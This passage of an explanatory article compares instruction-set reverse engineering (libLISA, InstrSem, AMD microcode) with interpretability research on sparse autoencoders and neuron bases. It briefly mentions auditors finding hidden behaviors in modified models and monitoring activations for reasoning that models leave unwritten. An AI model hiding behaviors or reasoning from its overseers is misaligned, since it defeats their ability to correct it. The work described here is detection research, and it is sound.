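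### Observing the processor before and after

Sandsifter produces a list of byte strings, but someone still has to find out what they do. libLISA finds instructions without using a disassembler and also works out what they do.

libLISA treats the processor as a function whose input is an instruction and a state, and whose output is a new state. The state consists of 769 bytes, which hold the general registers, the vector registers and the flags (single bits that record facts about a result, such as whether it was zero), plus any memory the instruction uses. NVLift's developers tested GPU instructions in a similar way with a debugger, but libLISA makes tens of millions of observations per instruction and needs a faster method. It runs a very small operating system in a virtual machine, which protects the main program from whatever the instruction does. To regain control, it normally places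 a breakpoint instruction directly after the one it is testing.

libLISA doesn't know in advance which memory an instruction uses, so it starts by providing none. The resulting page faults show which addresses the processor tried to reach. libLISA looks for a formula that gives these addresses from the register values, provides that memory, and repeats the process until the faults stop.

Next, it works out which parts of the old state affect which parts of the new one. It runs the instruction on two states that differ in only some places and compares the results. For example, `ADD AL, BL` (encoded as 00000000 11011000) adds the lowest byte of register RBX to the lowest byte of RAX. Changing the old value of AL or BL can change the new values of AL, the carry flag and the zero flag. The address of the next instruction depends only on the current address. Craaijo and colleagues call these relationships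 dataflows.

### Infer, generalize, specialize

At this point, libLISA has inferred the dataflows of one instruction. It repeats the analysis for 16 variants, each with one of the 16 bits flipped. Four of these flips in the second byte change only which register the instruction uses:

| Second byte | Instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 11011000 | `ADD AL, BL` | none (the original) |
| 11011001 | `ADD CL, BL` | AL becomes CL |
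| 11011010 | `ADD DL, BL` | AL becomes DL |
| 11010000 | `ADD AL, DL` | BL becomes DL |
| 11001000 | `ADD AL, CL` | BL becomes CL |

The last two bits affect the first register, and two bits in the middle affect the second. libLISA tries the one remaining value of each field and generalizes the results to the pattern

00000000 110bb0aa

where aa selects the first register and bb the second. In both fields, 00, 01, 10 and 11 stand for RAX, RCX, RDX and RBX. The pattern covers 4 × 4 = 16 instructions.

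This pattern is only a guess, because libLISA flipped one bit at a time and two bits could interact. DERIVE made a similar assumption about operands and left its users to handle many of the exceptions. libLISA looks for exceptions itself. It picks other instructions that fit the pattern, gives them the same input values as the original, and checks whether the results match.

Craaijo and colleagues illustrate this step with an imaginary processor with four-bit instructions. Flipping the bits of 0100 suggests the pattern 0baa, where b selects the destination and aa selects the source. But when the source register contains 5, the instruction 0110 produces 10 and 0010 produces 37. The two evidently perform different calculations, so b does more than select a destination. libLISA then specializes the pattern to 01aa by restoring that bit to its original value. It repeats this process until it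 finds no more exceptions.

libLISA's patterns can differ from the manual's description. On x86, each register field in `ADD AL, BL` has three bits, and the zero before aa or bb in the pattern is the field's third bit. Setting that bit selects the second-lowest byte of a register instead of the lowest, so the pattern excludes those instructions and other patterns have to cover them. Craaijo and colleagues consider it impossible to recover the manual's own divisions from a chip's behavior. Their patterns only have to be broad enough to make the search feasible.

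To search the whole instruction set, libLISA starts with the byte 00 and repeatedly analyzes the next candidate that no pattern covers. For example, a single pattern covers all 2⁶⁸ encodings of an instruction that puts a 64-bit constant in any of 16 registers, so libLISA can skip the rest after analyzing one. In a region of invalid candidates, it tries candidates at random and keeps the lowest valid one, stopping after 250,000 tries in a row without finding a lower one. It uses tunneling only for valid instructions that it cannot analyze.

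### Finding the calculation

The dataflows show that AL and BL affect the result, but not how. libLISA proposes a formula that fits a few observations, then tests it on up to two million random states. If the chip's result differs from the formula's, libLISA adds that case to the observations and tries another formula.

For `ADD AL, BL`, with x and y standing for the old values of AL and BL, the formulas are:

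| Part of the new state | Formula |
|---|---|
| AL | (x + y) mod 256 |
| Carry flag | 1 if x + y > 255, otherwise 0 |
| Zero flag | 1 if (x + y) mod 256 = 0, otherwise 0 |
| Address of the next instruction | current address + 2 |

Ordinary random numbers make poor tests because many instructions behave unusually only for rare values. For example, when a processor adds 1 to a 32-bit number, only one of the 4.3 billion possible inputs produces a carry out of the highest bit. libLISA therefore shifts its random numbers left and right to produce many values with long runs of zeros or ones.

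libLISA has no list of instructions, but people still gave it a good deal of knowledge. They told it which registers exist, and they supplied 143 templates for calculations on integers and 553 for conditions. A template might add two values, for example, or test whether one of them is zero. libLISA only has to choose the templates, fill in their blanks and combine them.

### Results from five processors

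Craaijo and colleagues ran libLISA on five processors, counting one Intel chip twice because it has two kinds of cores. They call each group of instructions that fits one pattern an "encoding."

| Processor | Instruction groups | Groups with formulas | Undocumented groups | Run time in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Ryzen 9 3900X | 118,025 | 106,002 | 2,569 | 7 |
| AMD Ryzen 7 7700X | 118,019 | 105,205 | 2,570 | 14 |
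| Intel Core i9-13900, performance cores | 118,135 | 105,666 | 0 | 21 |
| Intel Core i9-13900, efficiency cores | 117,605 | 105,445 | 0 | 13 |
| Intel Xeon Silver 4110 | 117,229 | 104,499 | 0 | 14 |

The paper reports formulas for roughly 88% of groups, although the table implies 89% to 90% for each processor. The lower figure probably comes from the comparison of all five processors, in which the search for formulas failed for 14,036 of 119,624 groups. The paper also gives the length of a run as three to four months, which is close to the average, but individual runs took from less than two months to almost five.

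To keep the search this short, the researchers excluded several prefixes, which are bytes before the opcode that modify an instruction. Including them would have made a run at least 84 times as long. Without them, the search still covers 97.36% of the instructions in a sample of Linux programs.

The many undocumented groups on the AMD chips appear to be variants of one documented instruction, VPERMQ, which rearranges parts of a vector register. They all behave like VPERMQ and differ from it in a single bit that AMD's decoder apparently ignores. The researchers found no undocumented groups on the Intel chips, but they used Intel's disassembler to decide what was documented. They acknowledge that it could have recognized an instruction that Intel's manuals omit.

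All five processors behaved identically for 95,170 groups. Many of the differences involve results that the manuals leave undefined. For example, after a program rotates AL nine places to the left through the carry flag, the Ryzen 3900X sometimes sets the overflow flag when the Xeon does not.

### Checking the results without an answer key

Nobody has a complete and trustworthy description of an x86-64 chip, so Craaijo and colleagues had no ground truth. Checking more than 100,000 groups by hand would have introduced errors, so they used several partial checks instead.

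To see whether libLISA had missed any instructions, the libLISA researchers extracted about 3.2 million instructions from Linux programs such as gcc and ssh. libLISA's patterns covered 99.99% of those within its scope, and the tested chips did not support the rest. They also generated an average of 7.7 million random instructions per processor, with similar results.

However, the program instructions belonged to only 4,975 groups on average, or about 4% of the total, and the random ones to 8,053. Programs mostly repeat common instructions, and random bytes mostly form instructions that have many possible byte strings. Both tests could miss a rare instruction with only one byte string, like 1c 05 in the earlier example.

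The researchers used an SMT solver, a program that can prove that two formulas always give the same result, to check libLISA's formulas against an existing model. Dasgupta and colleagues had built that model by extending an automatically learned one by hand, which took eight months of work. On the Ryzen 3900X, the two models agreed on 1,539 kinds of instruction and disagreed on 32. Craaijo and colleagues traced 28 of the disagreements to errors in the older model and four to libLISA. On the other processors, libLISA was wrong in three to seven cases, so its error rate was below half a percent on every processor.

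libLISA's errors show the weakness of random testing. VPTEST sets the zero flag if certain bits are all zero. When both operands were the same 256-bit register, libLISA never tested a register containing only zeros, so it inferred that the flag was always 0, a formula that had passed two million tests in a row. Some errors varied by processor. libLISA got one form of ADC, an addition that includes the carry flag, wrong on the first AMD chip but right on the second, and got another form right on the first but wrong on the second. Comparing several runs could therefore reveal some errors without any outside model.

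The agreement with the older model is good evidence, but the two models are not fully independent. According to Ueyama and Shinagawa, Strata, which produced the automatically learned part of the older model, also works by running instructions on random inputs. It starts with a few dozen instructions described by hand and searches for a short sequence of known instructions that gives the same results as each new one. Because both systems rely on running instructions, they could miss the same rare case. The comparison also could not cover the roughly 11,000 groups that only libLISA describes.

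The researchers used libLISA's formulas to emulate small Linux programs such as `ls` and `date`. They checked every step against the real processor, 1,244,385 instructions in all, and found no differences. This is strong evidence that the formulas are correct for the common instructions these programs use. They had to write three instructions by hand, including the one that calls the operating system, and treated four more as doing nothing.

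### InstrSem and other instruction sets

Craaijo and colleagues expected their approach to work on other processors, but tested it only on x86-64. *InstrSem*, by Hetterich, Thomas and colleagues at the CISPA research center in Germany, covers several instruction sets. For each one, it needs only a simple model of the architecture and a small program that runs instructions.

InstrSem starts with one bit pattern, runs it on systematically varied states, and looks for a compact mathematical function to explain each part of the state that changed. Like libLISA, it then changes bits of the instruction to find the fields and extend its description from one bit pattern to the whole instruction.

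The researchers ran InstrSem on LoongArch, the instruction set of the Chinese chip designer Loongson. In 77 hours, it recovered 136 instructions, which cover 1,009,055,744 bit patterns, or almost a quarter of all 32-bit patterns. That averages 7.4 million patterns per instruction. The number of patterns depends mostly on large constants in the instructions, so it is a poor measure of how much of the instruction set InstrSem recovered. In *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix*, which explains how to repeat their experiments, Hetterich, Thomas and colleagues (2026) expect at least 600 million patterns after ten hours.

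The same distinction probably explains two different results for RISC-V. The paper reports correct semantics for more than 97.81% of the base 64-bit instruction set, while the appendix reports 34 of 38 instructions, or 89.5%. The figures are compatible if the first counts bit patterns. A RISC-V instruction with two registers and a 12-bit constant has 2²², or about 4.2 million, bit patterns, while one with three registers has 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Failing on a few instructions with fewer bit patterns would hardly affect the first percentage. The 34 of 38 figure is more useful to someone writing a disassembler.

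RISC-V has a public specification, so this test had a reference to check results against, which libLISA's lacked. But the published experiments run mostly in QEMU, a processor emulator, so they measure how well InstrSem recovers the emulator's behavior, which can differ from the chip's. For example, a QEMU bug report describes floating-point vector comparisons that QEMU accepts but that do not exist on the Loongson 3A5000. InstrSem also found differences between QEMU and Loongson hardware, as well as instructions that crash QEMU.

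InstrSem's most striking finds are undocumented LoongArch vector instructions. jia.je's *Undocumented Intrinsics* describes one such instruction, `xvfscaleb.s`, which InstrSem may or may not have found. It multiplies each of eight floating-point numbers by a power of two, and jia.je tested it on a real chip. Neither the compiler nor the assembler supports it, so programmers have to enter its machine code as a number.

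### A first foothold in AMD's microcode

Sandsifter, libLISA and InstrSem can all run any byte string. In *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode*, Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues (2017) set out to recover the encoding of the microcode inside AMD processors. This was harder because ordinary programs cannot run microcode directly and the team had no assembler or disassembler for it.

They chose the K8 and K10 families, which AMD released between 2003 and 2013, because these chips accept microcode updates without a strong cryptographic check. An update contains new microinstructions in groups of three and a list of up to eight addresses in the chip's permanent microcode. When the processor reaches one of those addresses, it runs the update's microinstructions instead. Others had already worked out much of the file format from updates that became public in 2004.

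The researchers could therefore load their own bits, but they didn't know what the bits meant or which addresses belonged to which x86 instruction. They started with a microinstruction that always crashed the processor. They loaded it for one address, ran one x86 instruction, and recorded whether the computer crashed. If it did, that instruction used the microcode at that address. Repeating the test for every address gave a map of the instruction's microcode. They then removed the addresses that their test software used.

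This required a lot of automation. Each computer could run 190 tests per minute, so testing 3,072 addresses for one x86 instruction would take about 16 minutes, plus 12 seconds to restart after each crash. Koppe and colleagues also wrote a small operating system for the tests, because an ordinary one runs background code that could have triggered the crash.

Once the researchers had located an instruction's microcode, they could replace it with other bit patterns, run the instruction, and check the registers. Bits that had similar effects, such as changing which register received the result, probably belonged to one field. The fields had fewer than ten bits, so they could try every value. At first, they put the same microinstruction in all three places of a group to avoid side effects from unknown ones. Later, they could fill the other two places with microinstructions that do nothing. They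 also got useful ideas about what to look for from an AMD patent, although almost all of its details differed from the real chips.

The researchers found four classes of microinstruction: arithmetic and logic, loads, stores, and special operations such as jumps. They then wrote new microcode that added steps to existing x86 instructions, including a division, and kept the original result. This is better evidence than a round trip through an assembler, because the new code worked only if they had understood what the microinstructions do. Their disassembler still recognized only about 40% of the instructions in AMD's existing updates. Many of these work on internal registers that no x86 program can read, so the researchers often could not observe their effects.

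### What execution leaves out

libLISA has the same problem with anything outside its 769 bytes of state. CLFLUSH removes data from the processor's caches, which are not part of that state, so libLISA would describe it as an instruction that does nothing. libLISA also ignores timing and the order in which several processor cores see each other's changes to memory. It can at least recognize some unsuitable instructions. One that returns a random number, for example, gives different results for the same input, and the search for a formula fails.

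libLISA's templates also cannot express floating-point calculations, although libLISA can find the registers that these instructions use. In the comparison with the older model, libLISA found 623 to 694 kinds of instruction without producing formulas for them, mostly because they involve floating-point operations. Strata avoided this problem by describing floating-point instructions in terms of other instructions. Craaijo and colleagues rejected that solution because the same description could then give different results on different processors.

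Privileged instructions, which only the operating system may use, pose a different problem. Sandsifter can detect that they exist, but it runs as an ordinary program, so it cannot determine what they do. Running them with full privileges could change the memory settings that the experiment depends on. libLISA assumes that these settings never change, and Craaijo and colleagues expect that supporting privileged instructions would require major changes to it. Sem86, an emulator that can run a whole operating system, still uses handwritten semantics inspired by libLISA's, but its developers plan to replace them with libLISA's synthesized semantics.

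Ueyama and Shinagawa instead started from Intel's manual. They used a language model to translate it into a formal description, tested the description on Intel and AMD chips, and used it to boot Linux and several other operating systems. Most of this took about four weeks, and the description covers 4,043 of the manual's 4,218 instructions. Booting the operating systems revealed errors in memory protection and exception handling that the tests of single instructions had missed.

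They point out that executing instructions cannot by itself show whether a processor's designers guarantee a behavior or one chip just happens to have it. BSF, for example, finds the position of the lowest 1 in a number. If the number is zero, Intel's manual leaves the result undefined, but AMD's manual specifies that the destination register keeps its old value. The first version of the model put a zero there, and Linux did not start because it relies on the register staying the same. Both the Intel and the AMD chips they tested preserve the old value. libLISA could have learned this behavior from either chip, but not that Intel does not guarantee it.

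The manual can also be wrong. On the chip, a 32-bit SHL (shift left) by zero places clears the upper half of the 64-bit register, but Intel's description implied that it changes nothing. Ueyama and Shinagawa reported the error, and Intel corrected its manual in June 2026.

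## How a feature basis is learned for a neural network

Developers cannot look up what a neural network's parts do, because an automatic training process sets the parameters and nobody assigns them meanings. In a 2022 essay, Olah compares a network to a compiled program and argues that reverse engineers face almost the same problem. They cannot understand a statement like y = x + 5 until they know what x and y stand for, and they usually have no variable names to help. They have to divide the program's memory into variables, then work out what each one represents.

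A large program has too many possible inputs for anyone to study its behavior case by case. Programmers instead read the code, which is a finite description of what happens for every input. Olah hopes researchers can read a network's parameters in the same way. But each parameter only describes how an earlier activation affects a later one, so researchers first have to know what the activations mean. In a few kinds of network, they can skip this step and describe everything in terms of inputs and outputs.

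The obvious way to divide an activation is into its separate numbers. In many layers, each number comes from a neuron, which adds up weighted inputs and applies an activation function. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, features are more likely to line up with neurons. Olah therefore calls the neurons a privileged basis and compares them to bytes in an ordinary computer's memory, most of which hold a single thing partly because the processor has instructions that work on bytes.

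Many neurons nevertheless seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Researchers also need to decide what counts as a feature. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a feature as any interpretable property that neurons encode. Olah finds such definitions unsatisfactory because they exclude features that people don't understand. Olah also rejects calling every function of the input a feature, since "car or cat" would then qualify. Olah instead suggests defining features as the independent units into which a representation divides, or as the things that would each get their own neuron in a large enough network. Neither can be measured directly, so learning methods instead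 favor sets of features in which only a few are active at once.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

The idea behind these methods is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. It can do this by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes little confusion as long as few features are active at the same time. If an activation x has n numbers and the network has m features, with m much larger than n, the hypothesis is that

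x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where each f is the direction of a feature and each a is its strength, which is zero for most features and never negative.

A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the directions and strengths from the activations alone. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained several on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The activations were the 2,304 numbers the model computed at layer 12 for each of 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. Each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on one GPU.

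The autoencoder has two steps. The encoder turns an activation into a list of coefficients, z, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimize the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over all the activations. The first term is the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is λ times the sum of the coefficients, and it pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active coefficients but a worse reconstruction. Researchers usually fix the length of the decoder's directions, because otherwise training could reduce the second term by making the coefficients smaller and the directions longer. A common variant called TopK has no such penalty and simply keeps the k largest coefficients for each activation.

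The columns of W_dec are the learned dictionary. For Gemma-2-2B it had 73,728 entries, or 32 for each dimension of the activation. The entries are numbered but unlabeled, so researchers label them afterwards by collecting the passages that activate each entry most strongly and asking a language model to describe what they have in common. The interpretability company Goodfire labeled a dictionary for Llama-3-8B this way, then used the entries to change the model's output.

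### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose that an activation has two numbers and the network has three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose also that training has found these directions, that the encoder multiplies the activation by each of them, and that the constants are zero.

| Active features | Activation | Products with f₁, f₂, f₃ | Coefficients after ReLU | Reconstruction |
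|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ with strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
| f₂ with strength 1 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| both | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the encoder recovers it exactly, because ReLU removes the negative products that the overlap produces. When f₁ and f₂ are both active, the encoder misses f₂ and underestimates f₁. No other weights would fix this for every pair, because the formula for the correct coefficient of f₁ depends on whether f₂ or f₃ is also active.

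The example also shows why sparsity matters. A dictionary with the four entries (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) can rebuild every point in the plane, so reconstruction alone does not favor the true directions. But this dictionary needs two coefficients, 0.5 and 0.87, to represent f₂ with strength 1, and they add up to 1.37 instead of 1. If features usually occur alone, the penalty therefore favors the true dictionary.

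The penalty makes the learned coefficients slightly too small. With λ = 0.2 and only f₁ active at strength 2, the correct coefficient gives a total loss of 0.40, while a coefficient of 1.9 gives 0.01 + 0.38 = 0.39.

A more serious problem arises if f₁ and f₂ nearly always occur together with equal strength. Their sum is (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. A dictionary entry in that direction represents the pair with a coefficient of 1, while the two correct entries need coefficients that total 2. Training would favor the combined entry, the equivalent of Olah's "car or cat." Training finds a compact description of the data, which matches the network's own features only if they are sparse and do not occur together too often.

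### How researchers check a dictionary

The simplest check is the reconstruction error, usually reported as explained variance:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always answering with the average scores 0.

Some errors affect the network's predictions more than others. Researchers therefore also replace the real activations with the reconstructions in the running network and measure its loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token. Suppose the loss is normally 3.0, rises to 3.1 with the reconstructions, and rises to 8.0 when zeros replace the activations. The reconstructions cause an increase of 0.1, compared with 5.0 for zeros, so they recover 98% of the loss. This is a better test of whether anything important is missing, but a dictionary with the wrong directions could still pass it, as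 the four-entry dictionary would.

Researchers check the labels with a second language model. In one version of the test, the model gets a label and some passages with highlighted tokens, and judges whether those tokens activate the entry. The score is the probability that it rates a correct highlight above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

An intervention tests whether a direction affects the network's behavior. Researchers raise or remove an entry's coefficient and check whether the output changes as expected from the entry's label. In one demonstration, mentioned on the podcast Cognitive Revolution, Anthropic set a Golden Gate Bridge feature in its Claude model to an artificially high level. A successful intervention is much better evidence than a plausible label, but it doesn't show that the direction is a single feature. In the two-dimensional example, pushing an activation toward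 (0.5, 0.87) would strengthen both f₁ and f₂.

None of these checks compares the dictionary with the network's true features, which nobody knows for a real language model. Researchers can get closer with networks trained on board games, because they know the position on the board. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess than from networks with random parameters. But knowing the position does not tell researchers how the network represents it. To know all the true features, they have to create the features themselves.

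### A test with 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations with 100 numbers each. They chose 3,200 random directions as the true features, then combined about 20 of them, with varying strengths, to make each activation. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these activations and gave each one the correct dictionary size and average number of active features. Researchers would not know either value for a real network.

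To see what the autoencoders had learned, they compared every true direction with the most similar dictionary entry. Similarity was the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8. It differs from TopK mainly in choosing the largest coefficients across a batch of activations instead of within each one. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that this looser limit allows training to settle on other solutions. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features.

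In a second test, some features were much rarer than others, as seems to be true in real networks. The most common could appear in one activation out of 16, and the rarest in one out of about 316,000. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the features the autoencoders recovered were common ones, which contribute most to the reconstruction.

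This is strong evidence that good reconstruction does not imply a correct dictionary. It is weaker evidence about how much of a real network's structure autoencoders miss, because real features probably do not have random directions or occur independently.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Heap and colleagues tested whether the usual scores would fall if a network had no learned structure to find. They took Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained parameters with random numbers with the same average and spread. They then trained TopK autoencoders on activations from both the original and the random networks, using 100 million tokens of text. A larger language model labeled 100 entries from each dictionary. As a control, they also fed the trained network random noise instead of words.

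In the largest model, the label scores of the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored little better than chance. The reconstruction scores were also similar. But the trained networks had an advantage in the smaller models, and Anthropic had found in 2023 that label scores could distinguish a trained one-layer network from a random one.

Heap and colleagues found that the dictionaries from the trained and random networks differed in how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained network, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represented more abstract things. In the random networks it stayed low, because most entries responded to one token or a few. An entry that is active only for a single word is easy to label, so it gets a high score even in a random network, which has learned nothing.

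One explanation is that text is already sparse, since any particular word is rare, and that a random network preserves this sparsity. In that case the autoencoder may describe the random network correctly. The experiment shows that a high label score is poor evidence of a learned feature, but the features found in trained networks may still be meaningful.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made the dictionary partly random instead. In one baseline they froze the decoder at random directions, and in another they froze the encoder the same way. In a third they let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The table compares these baselines with fully trained autoencoders.

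| Measure | Fully trained | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single entries match known concepts, such as sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely changing entries edits the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The differences are surprisingly small, especially for the last measure, which is a kind of intervention. However, the baselines are only partly random. The first two still train the other half of the autoencoder. The third lets a direction turn until its similarity to the starting point is 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees, so a direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so even this limited turn allows substantial learning. The results are good evidence that these scores are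 not enough to validate a dictionary, but not that training contributes almost nothing.

Korznikov and colleagues also cite studies in which the learned dictionary depended heavily on the random seed and on settings such as its size.

### The return to individual neurons

Problems like these have renewed interest in neurons, which researchers can study without training a second model. Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features for tracing how a language model produces an answer.

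In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made the much broader argument that many researchers had misread the early examples that persuaded them that networks store unrelated things in the same neurons. Its author, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped to find those examples and had also been persuaded by them. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to both.

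Cammarata blames flaws in InceptionV1's design for most of the confusion. With later design improvements, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than ones that mixed unrelated things. This is evidence against superposition as the explanation for the mixing in InceptionV1, since superposition should cause more mixing in smaller networks.

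Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as a single job and on the cutoff for weak activations.

During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy," then "diy," and later "do it yourself," which does not contain "iy." Cammarata considers this ordinary growth from one idea to the next. A sufficiently inventive researcher could probably connect almost any two ideas this way, so what counts as related is especially important. Watching the neuron during training provides a check, because the connection's steps have to appear in the right order.

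*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* also summarizes replies from other researchers, who were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Even if Hilton is right, individual neurons could still be the right units, since knowing what the parts represent is only the first step toward understanding how they work together.

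*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those parts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, and another model used these to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The predictions were 95% accurate, but the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron token by token. The simulated activity repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that the test could repair. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

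The sparsity result does not fully carry over to other models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues had kept. The number needed rose about twentyfold because the larger models have many more neurons. Tracing a single prediction in a larger model would therefore mean examining more neurons, even if each one were easy to understand.

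Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both a question about password-cracking software and a question about the author of a Gospel. The inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the answer "John" more likely, for the program John the Ripper and for the apostle. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once no more than about 1% of the time. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

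The 1% in the first result includes only neurons that contribute unrelated concepts at once, not those that contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another. This result therefore shows that a neuron's contribution to a particular answer is usually clear, but not that the neuron has the same meaning everywhere.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons changed a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in modified models.

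These results make individual neurons a serious alternative to learned dictionaries, at least in layers that have neurons. Many dictionaries, including those for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia, describe the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. No activation function acts on the separate numbers in this total, so there is less reason to expect them to line up with features. Shone and Dunlap treat each neuron as adding a fixed direction to the total. This gives researchers a set of directions without a second model, though it may not be the set that best describes the total.

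Some researchers have made the search for a complete set of parts a lower priority. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes investigating why models misbehave and monitoring activations for reasoning that a model does not write down.

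## Which conditions for success carry over to neural networks

Interpretability researchers often compare their work to reverse engineering software. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early statement of this aim by Elhage and colleagues. They hoped to work out the computations of transformers, the networks behind most language models, much as a programmer might turn a complicated binary (a compiled program) into readable source code. Asked to define the field on the podcast AXRP (2023), Neel Nanda called that an "annoyingly fuzzy question" and began with the same analogy.

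Recovering an instruction set is a closer precedent than ordinary reverse engineering in one respect, which is that the vocabulary is missing at the start. A programmer who opens an ordinary binary has a disassembler that names every operation, but Carne had no such tool for the ADF7242, and libLISA started without a list of instructions. Both efforts involved proposing a set of parts, predicting what would happen if those parts were real, and revising them when a prediction failed. Researchers looking for features in neural networks have to do the same. libLISA shows that this can succeed, since it produced formulas for most of the instruction groups it found. If the missing vocabulary is the main difficulty, this is probably the best precedent that software offers.

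How far the precedent applies to neural networks depends on what made the work possible. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) divides the reverse engineering of an engine, a program or a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. People recovering instruction sets had favorable conditions at every step.

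| Condition | Work that relied on it | Do neural networks meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A finite, discrete code | DERIVE, bit flipping | No for learned directions, partly for neurons |
| A designed code shared by many programs | assemblers for NVIDIA GPUs | Mostly not |
| Fields that can be varied separately | DERIVE | Partly, because the effects of changes interact |
| An oracle that names the parts | Hayes and colleagues, DocumentSASS | Only for inputs and outputs |
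| Familiar concepts to map onto | libLISA, NVLift | Partly |
| An exact test of a finished answer | Gai's assembler | The test exists, but no simple explanation passes it |
| Known cases for practice | DERIVE, InstrSem | Partly, and mostly in artificial networks |

### Dividing the network into parts

Every bit of an instruction is 0 or 1, and each field has a definite beginning and end. DERIVE could therefore try all 32 values of a register field, and Hayes and colleagues could learn from a single flip that a bit did not belong to an operand. Timing was harder to work out because no field in the machine code describes how the GPU reads its registers. Huerta and colleagues had to infer the design from cycle counts, and never found one that matched every experiment.

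Computers also store activations as bits, but those bits are not the units researchers want. A feature can point in any direction and have almost any strength. A direction that is wrong by five degrees still has a cosine similarity of 0.996 to the correct one, so an experiment is unlikely to give as clear a yes or no as flipping a bit does.

There may also be more than one good answer. The dictionary for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 entries for activations of 2,304 numbers. If a list of coefficients z rebuilds an activation, so does z + n for any n that satisfies

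W_dec n = 0

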